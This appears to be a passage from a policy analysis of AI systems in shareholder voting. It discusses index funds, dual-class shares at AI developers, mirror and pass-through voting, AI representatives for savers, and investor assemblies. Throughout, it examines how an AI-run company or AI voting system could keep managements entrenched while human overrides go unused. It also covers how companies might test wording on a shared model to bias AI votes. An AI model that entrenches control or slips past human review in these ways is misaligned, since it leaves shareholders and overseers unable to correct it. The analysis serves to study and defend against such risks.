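Index funds have since become less willing to back challengers. In 2025 only one activist campaign won the support of all three big managers, according to Goswami. Few contests now reach a vote. Crozier and colleagues counted one by 1 June 2026 among companies worth at least $250 million. It was at the supermarket chain Ingles Markets, where the challenger's only candidate won. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) also lists a win for challengers at the payments company WEX, which Crozier and colleagues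 don't count.

Researchers disagree about whether activism is declining. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore found that campaigns at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, had fallen by nearly 75% since 2024, while the proportion aimed at board contests rose from 7% to 38%. That works out to about 10 campaigns aimed at board contests in 2026 for every 7 in 2024, so such contests may have become slightly more common. The advisory firm Anteris counted 104 campaigns at larger companies by mid-June, up from 88 a year earlier, and only six of the 98 that had finished went to a vote (Governance Intelligence).

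Activists gained 41 of their 45 board seats in early 2026 through negotiated settlements, according to Barclays figures cited by Crozier and colleagues. The cruise company Norwegian added five directors without a contest after the hedge fund Elliott publicly demanded changes. Companies settle partly because they can't predict how shareholders would vote. If managements could count on the index funds' votes, they would have less reason to settle, and activists would lose influence even at companies where they never forced a vote.

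Index funds' opposition also helps activists find targets. About 12% of the companies that lost an advisory vote on executive pay in 2025 had attracted an activist by 2026, compared with a usual rate of about 5%, according to a separate *2026 Proxy Season Review* on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A voting system that approved nearly every pay plan would remove some of these signals.

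Large active owners can still defeat management without much help. Shareholders of the outsourcing company TaskUs rejected a management-backed buyout after two investment firms with 25% of the shares opposed it. This check is strongest at smaller companies, where a single investor can afford a quarter of the shares.

### If active investors also hand over their votes

One attentive investor can start a campaign, but winning it takes many votes. In the company with 100 shares, passive funds cast 25 of the 79.6 votes. If the same AI voting system also decided the votes on 15 of the 45 active shares, it would control 40 votes, just over half. Activists could then win only if the system voted with them or they persuaded someone to overrule it.

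The system might well vote as active investors want, since they would presumably tell it to seek high returns, and the model that Bakker and colleagues trained on share prices often opposed management in close votes. AI could also make it cheaper to find badly run companies and build a case against their boards, so more investors could afford to try. The greater danger is that active funds would adopt the index funds' software and, with it, their general policies, which favour sitting directors.

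An activist fund could be run by AI. If such a fund replaced the board of an AI-run company, it would break the control loop, because the managements in the loop would no longer determine the vote. But no human would have decided to replace the board. Individual shareholders who asked a chatbot how to vote would keep more control, as long as they read the answer before voting. If they signed a standing instruction to follow the chatbot, they would be in much the same position as the nurse.

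### Founders, trusts and the AI developers

Index funds can't choose the board at a company whose founder or trust holds enough special votes. These arrangements have become more common. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

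Anthropic has five classes, which it described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before listing.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Other employees | Certain limited matters | No |
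| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general matters include electing the directors that the trust doesn't choose. If the co-founders agree, they can fill those seats no matter how the index funds vote. If no majority of them agrees, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public's votes decide. Lichtenberg adds that the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have been in the holding company for 90 days. Even then, index funds could help to elect only a minority of the directors, because the trust's right to choose the majority never expires.

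The trust's members have no financial interest in the company. Four of its five seats are filled, and the members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. They are a check only if they follow what the company does. They receive advance notice of some important board actions, according to an earlier description of the trust, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule them.

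SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gives one person, Elon Musk, even more power. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the company listed (Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026)). Only Class B holders can remove him, and their rights have no end date. A group of pension funds complained that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to be removed (Fortune (2026)).

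OpenAI isn't publicly traded yet, so index funds don't vote on its board. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the company as controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

Special voting rights keep other companies from choosing a developer's board, even when the holders of those rights aren't paying attention. But founders who run the company can't provide an outside check on its management. If Musk let an AI system run SpaceX and vote his shares, the system could keep itself in charge without help from index funds or other companies.

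These structures also make it less likely that AI developers and other firms will control one another. A developer's model might influence votes at hundreds of companies, but those companies couldn't use index funds to change the developer's board in return.

### What the law requires of people

Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, so every board there has humans with the power to switch off an AI manager. Unlike shareholders, directors can't vote by proxy, so they would have to approve the system's proposals themselves, though the rule doesn't require them to think about those proposals. On a board of nine, removing the system would usually take five votes, so one attentive director could do little more than argue, resign or alert outsiders.

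The law places some limits on directors' inattention. In a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, Delaware courts have held that directors breach their duties if they make no attempt to oversee the company or knowingly ignore serious warning signs. Shareholders seldom win such cases. An AI manager might make them harder to win by giving the board thorough monthly reports, which would be good evidence of a system of oversight even if no director read them.

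Fund managers have a separate duty under the SEC's rule 206(4)-6 to have policies reasonably designed to make sure that they vote in their clients' best interests, as Asaro, Altman and Daniel explain in *SEC Investment Management Director Questions ‘Vote-All’ Proxy Practices*. A manager could break that rule by letting software vote without any safeguards, but could probably comply by having a good written policy and regularly checking a sample of votes. American law also generally requires fund boards to approve the manager's contract each year, so a board that disliked how its manager used AI could threaten not to renew the contract. At Vanguard or BlackRock, though, replacing the manager would mean taking the fund away from the company that created it.

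Daly of the SEC has suggested that managers who habitually follow the same proxy advisor on matters affecting control of a company might count as a "group" under securities law. They would then have to make extra disclosures and might have to give up some trading profits. The same reasoning could apply to managers who use the same AI model. Asaro and colleagues doubt that investors can act together without knowing of one another's existence, and Daly raised the idea only as something to consider. If the SEC adopted the idea, managers would have a strong reason to use different systems or to review contested votes themselves.

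Funds publish their votes once a year on Form N-PX, which covers the 12 months to June and is due by the end of August. A vote in May can therefore stay private for three months, by which time the new board is well established. The form also doesn't record whether a person or a program made the decision. Adding that and the date someone opened the ballot would cost managers little and let outsiders test the argument's second premise directly.

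Lawsuits need only one determined plaintiff, unless a company limits who can sue, as SpaceX does. *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from the Council of Institutional Investors, a group of large investors, objected to SpaceX's plan to send most disputes to a Texas court or to arbitration and to ban class actions. Shareholders would also need to own 3% of the company to sue on its behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is a $30 billion stake, which few investors other than the founder and the biggest fund managers have on their own. A rule like this would make index funds' staff gatekeepers for lawsuits as well as votes.

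Shareholders can also use proposals to ask a company for information. Shareholders in a listed fund manager, for example, can ask how its AI system votes. The SEC wants to rescind the federal rule that gets many such proposals onto the ballot. McRitchie, the investor who criticised one-sided standing instructions, is urging Congress to oppose the change (McRitchie, 2026, *Lobby Day*).

### Savers, lenders and governments

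The nurse can sell her fund, but that would do very little to a control loop. Suppose a tenth of the money in passive funds left and active investors bought the shares. In the company with 100 shares, the passive funds would have 22.5 votes instead of 25 and would need about 30% of the other votes to win, up from 27%. Savers would leave on that scale only if they knew how their managers vote and cared enough to give up a cheap fund, and many can choose only from their employer's list. Crozier and colleagues report that most fund investors who are offered a say in voting either ignore the offer or choose the manager's policy.

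Investors who provide new money have more power, because they can refuse to fund a particular company. OpenAI recently cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, and lowered its valuation, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, but has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so it may need outside investors for years. A mature AI-run company that paid for everything out of its profits could ignore such investors.

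Lenders watch for different problems. A missed payment can let them demand their money back even if no one has been studying the company's board, and that right would still work if the lenders used AI. But a profitable company in a control loop would keep paying. Some loan agreements even protect sitting directors by letting lenders demand repayment if shareholders replace most of the board with people the old board didn't approve.

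Governments have the broadest powers, including the power to change the rules on who may vote. A single law could require a named person to decide each contested vote, so governments wouldn't need to watch every election. Thirteen states have already sued the Big Three over coal, which shows that officials will challenge how index funds use their influence. Congress is considering a bill that would limit robo-voting, according to Crozier and colleagues. But a limit on following proxy advisors might not cover a manager's own AI system, and lawmakers usually act only after a problem becomes visible. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that governments may become less responsive to people as they depend less on human work and taxes.

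### An override that nobody uses

Many of these checks depend on someone who has the power to intervene but may never use it. Suppose the head of stewardship at an index fund can change any vote before an AI system submits it, but hasn't changed one in ten years. American securities law would normally still treat him as having voting power, because he can direct the votes whether or not he does. But if he never looks at the ballots, no human is checking the AI system in practice, and the outcome is the same as it would be without him.

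Legal powers can remain in force long after anyone last used them. The British monarch can still refuse to approve a bill that Parliament has passed, but last did so in 1708.

Reviewers may be paying attention even if they never override a vote. In the 2025 season, Vanguard supported 99.3% of directors at S&P 500 companies, according to Business Wire. That record could have come from a careful reviewer who thought nearly all of the directors were adequate or from a program set to approve almost everyone.

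An override can affect what companies do even if it is never used. If managements believe that the head of stewardship would step in after an accounting fraud, they may avoid fraud, and he may never need to act. But they need some reason to believe this, and if he overlooked several obvious failures over ten years, they would probably stop expecting him to step in.

The number of overrides is more informative when compared with the system's error rate. Suppose the system makes 20,000 recommendations on directors a year, roughly the number BlackRock votes on, and 1% are plainly wrong. If reviewers caught even one error in fifty, the chance of a year with no overrides would be less than 2%. Such a year would suggest that nobody was reading the recommendations, unless the system made far fewer mistakes than its owner thought.

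A manager could test its reviewers directly by planting recommendations that break its written policy and withdrawing them before the ballots go in. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the manager planted 20 errors and reviewers missed them all, it could be 95% confident that they catch fewer than about 14% of errors like these. The test would work best if some of the errors were in contested elections, where a control loop would do the most damage and staff are most likely to be paying attention.

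Reviewers must also be able to vote without the system. After years of relying on it, a stewardship team might have no analysts who had compared rival slates, and no source of research except the software. Switching the system off for a few weeks during the voting season would show whether the team could still do the work. Company directors could likewise switch off an AI manager for a trial period, although a failed trial would do much more harm than a few badly considered votes.

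## Proposals to move the vote away from fund managers

If a fund manager's staff don't review its votes, someone else could decide how to vote. Index funds could also stop voting, or copy how other shareholders vote. They could let savers choose a voting policy, give each saver an AI representative, or take instructions from a randomly chosen group of savers. All of these would take power from the big managers and their software, but some would make it cheaper for companies to control one another by buying shares.

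### What American law now allows

According to Hu and colleagues, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the White House might require large index fund managers to vote in line with the clients who chose to vote. President Trump's Executive Order 14366, issued that December, seems to have been narrower. The SEC describes it as an order to review the rules on proxy advisors and doesn't mention any instruction on how index funds should vote.

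The INDEX Act, which Senator Dan Sullivan first introduced in 2022, would go further. Hu and colleagues report that the current bill would require funds above a certain size to split their votes in the same proportions as a company's other shareholders. Savers could override this for their own part of the fund, and a manager that complied would automatically satisfy its fiduciary duty on voting.

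On 1 December 2026 the SEC published release IA-7041, its guidance on voting for passive clients. The guidance requires no changes, but it lets a manager and a passive client agree that the manager won't vote, will only vote "abstain", or will vote only on certain matters. Almazora reports that it also permits mirror voting and pass-through voting. Dechert's *SEC IM Director Shares Views on Proxy Voting* reports that Daly, the SEC's investment management director, had already said in January that managers need not vote on everything.

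The fund's board, not the individual investor, consents to the manager voting the fund's shares. If the manager's contract grants broad discretion but doesn't mention voting, the manager still gets the vote, because the SEC treats that discretion as including it.

The guidance also allows a hybrid arrangement in which the manager votes only on matters such as mergers and contested board elections. This could do more to guard against a control loop than the bolder reforms. Very few contested elections reach a vote each year, so a stewardship team that stopped voting on thousands of unopposed directors could study every contested election. But a fund could also agree to skip the contested elections and let software vote on the rest.

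### Not voting at all

The law professor Dorothy Lund made the best-known case for passive funds to abstain from voting in 2017. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, she argued that these funds have too little incentive to vote well, that their votes therefore distort the result, and that the decision should return to investors who chose to own the company. *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026) similarly criticises regulators for responding to these weak incentives by making intermediaries vote anyway.

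In the company with 100 shares, 54.6 votes remain if the passive funds abstain, and challengers need just over half of them, 27.3, to replace the board. If the passive funds all backed the board, the challengers would need 39.8 of those same votes, or 73%. When the funds abstain, a board therefore can't protect itself by influencing their voting software.

Some of the remaining shareholders may not vote carefully either. In *Optional Shareholder Voting*, Iliev and Lowry (2026) studied institutions that are already free not to vote, including hedge funds and private wealth managers. From 2023 to 2025, only 44% cast any votes on executive pay, and 33% had a policy of never voting. On their smallest holdings, those that voted backed management 5 percentage points more often than mutual funds did, but on their largest they backed it 4 points less often. Iliev and Lowry's explanation is that research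 is worthwhile only for large holdings, and that siding with management is the easiest way to vote on the others.

Abstention can also prevent an election. If passive funds return no ballots in the company with 100 shares, the remaining 54.6 shares barely meet a quorum of more than half. If management's allies owned five of those shares and stayed away too, the 49.6 left would fall short of a quorum, and the directors would keep their seats. A court could eventually order a meeting without the usual quorum. Brokers make this tactic harder, because they can vote some customers' shares on routine items, and those shares count as present. Funds could avoid the problem by returning ballots marked "abstain".

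### One meeting in ten, or three in a hundred

In the June 2026 version of their study, Hu and colleagues estimated that one meeting in ten would have missed its quorum if index funds had stayed away. The SEC's guidance cites a figure of about 3% from the September version.

Neither the SEC nor the abstract of the revised study explains the drop. The abstract mentions a "refined vote-counting methodology", so the researchers may have changed how they count the shares present. A different assumption about quorum rules could have had a similar effect. The June version gives three estimates, as percentages of ballot items, not meetings.

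| Quorum rule | Items without a quorum |
|---|---|
| One third of the shares at every company | 3.77% |
| Each company's own rule | 10.13% |
| A majority of the shares at every company | 10.93% |

The middle figure, 10.13%, is hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' statement that most public companies have adopted the one-third minimum. If most had, the figure should be much closer to 3.77%. If failures were spread evenly, 10.13% would mean only about one item in nine came under a one-third rule. Either the description of company rules or the estimate based on them is probably wrong.

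An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Empirical Study of “Mirror Voting”* (Partnoy and Bishop, 2025), estimated that 1.4% of director elections would lack a quorum if all institutional investors abstained. That is lower than the 3% figure, even though institutions own far more shares than index funds and their absence should cause more failures. The 3% figure is the most recent, but the estimates clearly depend so much on the method that it is only a rough guide.

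### Copying the other shareholders

Under mirror voting, index funds still vote their shares, but in the same proportions as the other shareholders. If 75% of the other votes favour a proposal, an index fund casts 75% of its votes for it and 25% against. Macey (2026), in *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets*, argues that this leaves decisions to investors who have spent time and money studying the company. Mirror voting would also leave a fund's AI voting system with almost nothing to decide, since splitting the votes takes only a simple calculation.

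Macey supports the idea but doesn't think simple copying is neutral. He and Nathan Atkinson, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describe a company in which an index fund owns 50 of the 100 shares. Only one of the other 50 shares is voted, and it is voted in favour of a proposal. The fund copies this 100% support by casting all its shares in favour, so 51 shares are present and the proposal passes.

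Copying also causes trouble when the law requires a majority of all shares, not just of those voted, as it does for mergers. Suppose that of the 50 active shares, 20 vote for a merger, 5 vote against and 25 don't vote. If only the active shares counted, the merger would fail, with 20 votes out of a possible 50. But the fund copies the 80% support among the votes cast and adds 40 of its own 50 votes in favor, so the merger passes with 60 out of 100.

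Atkinson and Macey would have the fund also match the proportion of shares that other shareholders leave unvoted. It would cast 20 votes for the merger and 5 against and leave 25 shares unvoted, so the merger would fail with 40 of 100 shares in favor. The drawback is that boycotting the meeting would become effective again. Hu and colleagues suggest a simpler fix, in which funds copy the other shareholders only if those shareholders vote enough of their shares, say a quarter.

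### Twelve changed results

Hu and colleagues used 644,954 ballot items from 2005 to 2025 to estimate how many results would have changed if index funds had followed each of several rules. The tests for ISS and Glass Lewis covered fewer items.

| What the index funds do | Changed results |
|---|---|
| Copy the other shareholders | 12 |
| Follow management | 1,439 |
| Abstain | 1,996 |
| Follow Glass Lewis | 2,346 |
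| Follow ISS | 2,890 |

On these figures, abstention changes about 166 times as many results as mirror voting. None of the 12 was a director election.

The figure of 12 follows almost entirely from an assumption. Hu and colleagues assumed that index funds had split their votes in the same proportions as the whole meeting, instead of using the funds' published votes. If that were true, the other shareholders must have split in those proportions too, so having the funds copy them could hardly change anything.

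The study's own example of a changed result, scaled down to 100 votes, shows the problem. A director wins by 55 to 45. Index funds cast 27 votes for the director and 3 against, while everyone else casts 28 for and 42 against. Under mirror voting, the index funds would split their votes in the same proportion as everyone else, and the director would lose by 60 to 40. But the study's method would treat the index funds as having split 55 to 45, and so would record no change.

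The 12 changes come from abstentions. The method assumes that index funds abstained as often as everyone else, and mirror voting turns those abstentions into votes, which can be enough to pass a proposal that fell just short. When Hu and colleagues ran a version without this effect, no results changed.

Mirror voting would probably have put Nelson Peltz on DuPont's board in 2015. He lost his bid for a seat by 53.8 million votes, while BlackRock and Vanguard, which backed the company, held 107.3 million shares. Even if only two thirds of BlackRock's shares and three quarters of Vanguard's were in index funds, those funds held about 76 million votes. Without them, Peltz would have been ahead by about 22 million. The study covers that year but reports no changes in any contested election.

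The researchers' other estimates are higher. Partnoy and Bishop had found 198 changes among 337,807 votes. According to the abstract of Hu and colleagues' revised study, mirror voting would have changed fewer than half a percent of outcomes, and perhaps far fewer. Half a percent of the June sample would be about 3,200 outcomes, more than the June estimate for abstention, so the ratio of 166 to one is unreliable.

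The study makes a convincing case that most corporate votes are too one-sided for any reasonable voting rule to change the result. But it can't show that mirror voting would leave the results of close board elections unchanged. Hu and colleagues say they are not arguing that mirror voting is the best reform. Partnoy has disclosed that he advises and has invested in iconik, a company whose software votes according to clients' preferences.

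### How little stock control would take

Mirror voting makes it cheaper to control a company, because every vote by an active shareholder brings some of the index funds' votes with it. Suppose that a share *p* of the stock mirrors and all the other shares vote. An investor who owns a share *x* of the stock casts *x*/(1 − *p*) of the votes that the funds copy, and so receives that fraction of the total. Control requires more than half:

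*x*/(1 − *p*) > 1/2, so *x* > (1 − *p*)/2

| Stock that mirrors | Stock needed for control |
|---|---|
| None | just over 50% |
| 25% | just over 37.5% |
| 50% | just over 25% |
| 80% | just over 10% |

If all the stock were voted by mirroring, there would be no votes to copy. The formula also applies to abstention, provided a majority of the votes cast decides the result. When some of the other shareholders don't vote either, control takes even fewer shares. In the company with 100 shares, it takes just over 27.3 rather than 37.5.

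Mirrored voting would lower the stake that companies need to control one another. In the ring of four firms described earlier, each firm had to own 17% of each of the others to close the ring. If a quarter of each firm's stock were voted by mirroring, a little more than 12.5% would be enough. If 80% were, each firm would need only about 3.4% of each of the others, which is below the 5% at which an investor must disclose a stake, unless the firms counted as a group. Outside savers could then own nearly 90% of every firm and still be unable to choose any of the boards.

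Mirror voting would therefore weaken a control loop that depends on voting software but help one built on cross-shareholdings. Control through cross-shareholdings is a distant danger. Even if the Big Three hold 33.4% of S&P 500 shares, as projected for 2038, and mirror-vote all of them, control of a company would still take a third of its stock. That stake would cost more than $4 billion at a company worth $13 billion, and the firms would have to buy such stakes in one another without regulators or other shareholders objecting.

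Mirroring would also give more influence to AI voting systems used by active investors. If one such system controlled 15 of the active shares in the company with 100 shares, it would decide 19% of the votes cast if the passive funds voted independently and 27% if they mirrored. That is still much less than the 50% it would decide if the passive funds used the same system. Mirroring could also amplify the votes that companies gain through shareholders' standing instructions to follow the board. If the company with 100 shares used such instructions to bring in 10 retail shares that had not voted before, and the other shareholders were evenly split, the mirroring funds would move about 2 votes from the challengers to the board.

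Active shareholders would probably behave differently if their votes counted for more. Lund and Talley (2026) criticize mirror voting partly for this reason in *House of Mirrors*. When a quarter of the stock is mirrored, each active share carries the weight of 1.33 shares, which makes it more worthwhile to study the company or to buy shares shortly before a contested vote to swing it. A study that re-tallies past votes can't measure either response.

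### Savers who choose a policy

Pass-through voting gives savers some say without requiring them to read ballots. Vanguard runs the largest programme for individual investors, which grew from 82,000 participants with $9 billion in assets in 2025 to 507,000 with $151.3 billion in 2026. Those 2026 assets are still less than 4% of the roughly $4 trillion eligible.

| Policy chosen, weighted by assets | 2025 | 2026 |
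|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | 24% | 38% |
| Follow the fund's own policy | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones policy focused on wealth | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis policy on ESG | 18% | 12% |
| Mirror the other shareholders | 1% | 1% |

The most popular choice lets each company's board decide how the saver's shares are voted. The effect is tiny for now, because this choice covers 38% of participating assets but only about 1.4% of eligible assets. Vanguard holds 9.7% of a typical S&P 500 company, however, and if all its savers chose in the same proportions, the board would automatically control the votes on about 3.7% of the company's shares.

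This would help managements stay in office but wouldn't let one company choose another's board. Retirement plans could come closer to allowing that. Nearly 80 plan sponsors, typically employers, take part in Vanguard's programme on behalf of more than a million savers. An AI-run firm could choose the board-aligned policy for its workers' plan and so support the managements of all companies, including those whose own plans supported its management. It couldn't single out one company's directors for removal, because each policy on the menu applies to all companies. Letting sponsors write their own policies would remove that safeguard, though American law requires sponsors to act for the plan's members.

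Pass-through voting also splits a large block of votes among several decision-makers. A company trying to influence the vote would have to persuade Vanguard's staff, Glass Lewis and Egan-Jones separately. *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied Vanguard's programme. According to Hu and colleagues, the paper found that two shareholder proposals that passed in 2024 would have failed if the programme had covered all indexed assets, because the popular policies favoured management.

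A conference report by the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI, 2026) describes a less one-sided result. The researchers concluded that voting choice weakens whatever position Vanguard takes, which can help or hurt activists. The law professor Merritt Fox doubted that the 14 changed votes the researchers identified reflected what savers wanted. In 11 of them, the ESG policy and the wealth-focused policy had produced the same vote, almost always against management. Perhaps outside advisors oppose management more readily than Vanguard does, whatever values their policies are supposed to express.

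Letting savers choose whether to vote can also make voting less informed. *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2026) models savers who can either vote themselves or leave the vote to the fund manager. If everyone wants the same thing, the choice improves decisions by bringing in more information. If savers disagree or information is costly, it can leave them worse off, because a manager with fewer votes has less reason to research how to cast them. Stewardship teams already spend very little on each company, so little research would be lost on most ballots. The loss would be greater in contested elections, where their staff do the most work.

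### An AI representative for every saver

Fulay and colleagues propose giving each saver an AI representative that learns the saver's views and votes accordingly. The nurse might want companies to cut carbon emissions except where that would threaten hospitals' supplies. Vanguard's menu doesn't include that policy, but a language model could apply it to hundreds of ballots.

The nurse would first answer multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and could update her answers later. The fund could then include her answers in a prompt to a general model, or train the model further on savers' answers. To check the model's accuracy, Fulay and colleagues would ask savers to vote on real proposals and compare their votes with the model's predictions.

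The fund would combine the predictions according to how much each saver had invested. If saver *i* has invested *sᵢ*, that saver's weight is *vᵢ* = *sᵢ* / Σ*sⱼ*. The model estimates a probability *πᵢ* that the saver would support the proposal, given the saver's preferences. The fund's estimated support is then:

Σ *vᵢ* × *πᵢ*

Suppose the nurse has invested $10,000 and two other savers have invested $30,000 and $60,000. The model estimates their probabilities of voting yes at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. Weighted by investment, support is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 51%. If the model first rounds each probability to a yes or a no, support rises to 70%. Fulay and colleagues would let the fund either split its votes in proportion or cast them all with the majority. The fund could therefore cast 51%, 70% or 100% of its votes in favor, depending on settings the savers might never see.

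AI representatives are less "incorruptible" than Fulay and colleagues claim. In the prompt-based version, every representative uses the same model, so they would all share any bias it has. If the model overstated every saver's support for sitting directors by 5 percentage points, total support would also be 5 points too high, however many savers there were. In a fund that votes all its shares with the majority, a rise from 48% to 53% would switch every share to the board's side. A company could look for wording that had this effect by testing its letters on the same model.

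A representative would also have the least information about its saver's views in board elections. The nurse may have views on emissions or executive pay, but she probably has none on which of two former bankers should join the board of a chemical company. Fulay and colleagues hope that models will eventually predict how savers would vote if they had time to study each issue. The further a prediction goes beyond what the saver has said, the more the model is making the decision itself.

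They also warn that savers might stop paying attention once a representative was voting for them, and might gradually lose the ability to judge its decisions. They want strong oversight and regular reports on what the representatives do. But savers would have to read the reports, and they would have representatives because they don't pay attention to votes. If savers neglected a million representatives that all ran on one model, those representatives would be no better at checking AI-run firms than a single AI voting system at Vanguard. They might be worse, because each vote would appear to reflect a human's judgment.

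The proposal would work better if savers took part. A saver who reviewed five contested elections a year and corrected the representative's choices would be an active human principal for those votes, and the corrections would improve later predictions. A fund could also stop voting the shares of any saver who hadn't confirmed their preferences for several years, so that neglected representatives lost the power to vote.

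### Investor assemblies

Another proposal is the investor assembly, which Fulay and colleagues describe and credit to Luigi Zingales and others. About 150 randomly chosen savers who agree to take part would meet to discuss difficult trade-offs and write guidelines for the fund manager. Members would hear from experts and one another, so their conclusions may be better informed than survey answers. Governments have used similar citizens' assemblies on questions such as abortion and electoral reform.

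Assemblies take time and money, and the people who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline. If savers were split 55 to 45 on a question, a random group of 150 would start with a majority for the less popular side about one time in ten. Powerful companies might also try to influence the members. This would be harder than influencing a permanent stewardship team, because random selection prevents a company from knowing in advance whom to approach, but the company could still shape the evidence that the members hear.

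General guidelines rarely settle a contest between two slates, so they would do little against a control loop if software applied them without supervision. An assembly could instead decide the contested elections. It couldn't review 20,000 directors, but few enough contests reach a vote that one group could spend a weekend on each. Paying 150 people $2,000 each would cost $300,000 per contest, a trivial sum for funds that manage trillions. The index funds' votes in those elections would then have active human principals, and companies would have to persuade 150 people they couldn't have identified a month earlier.
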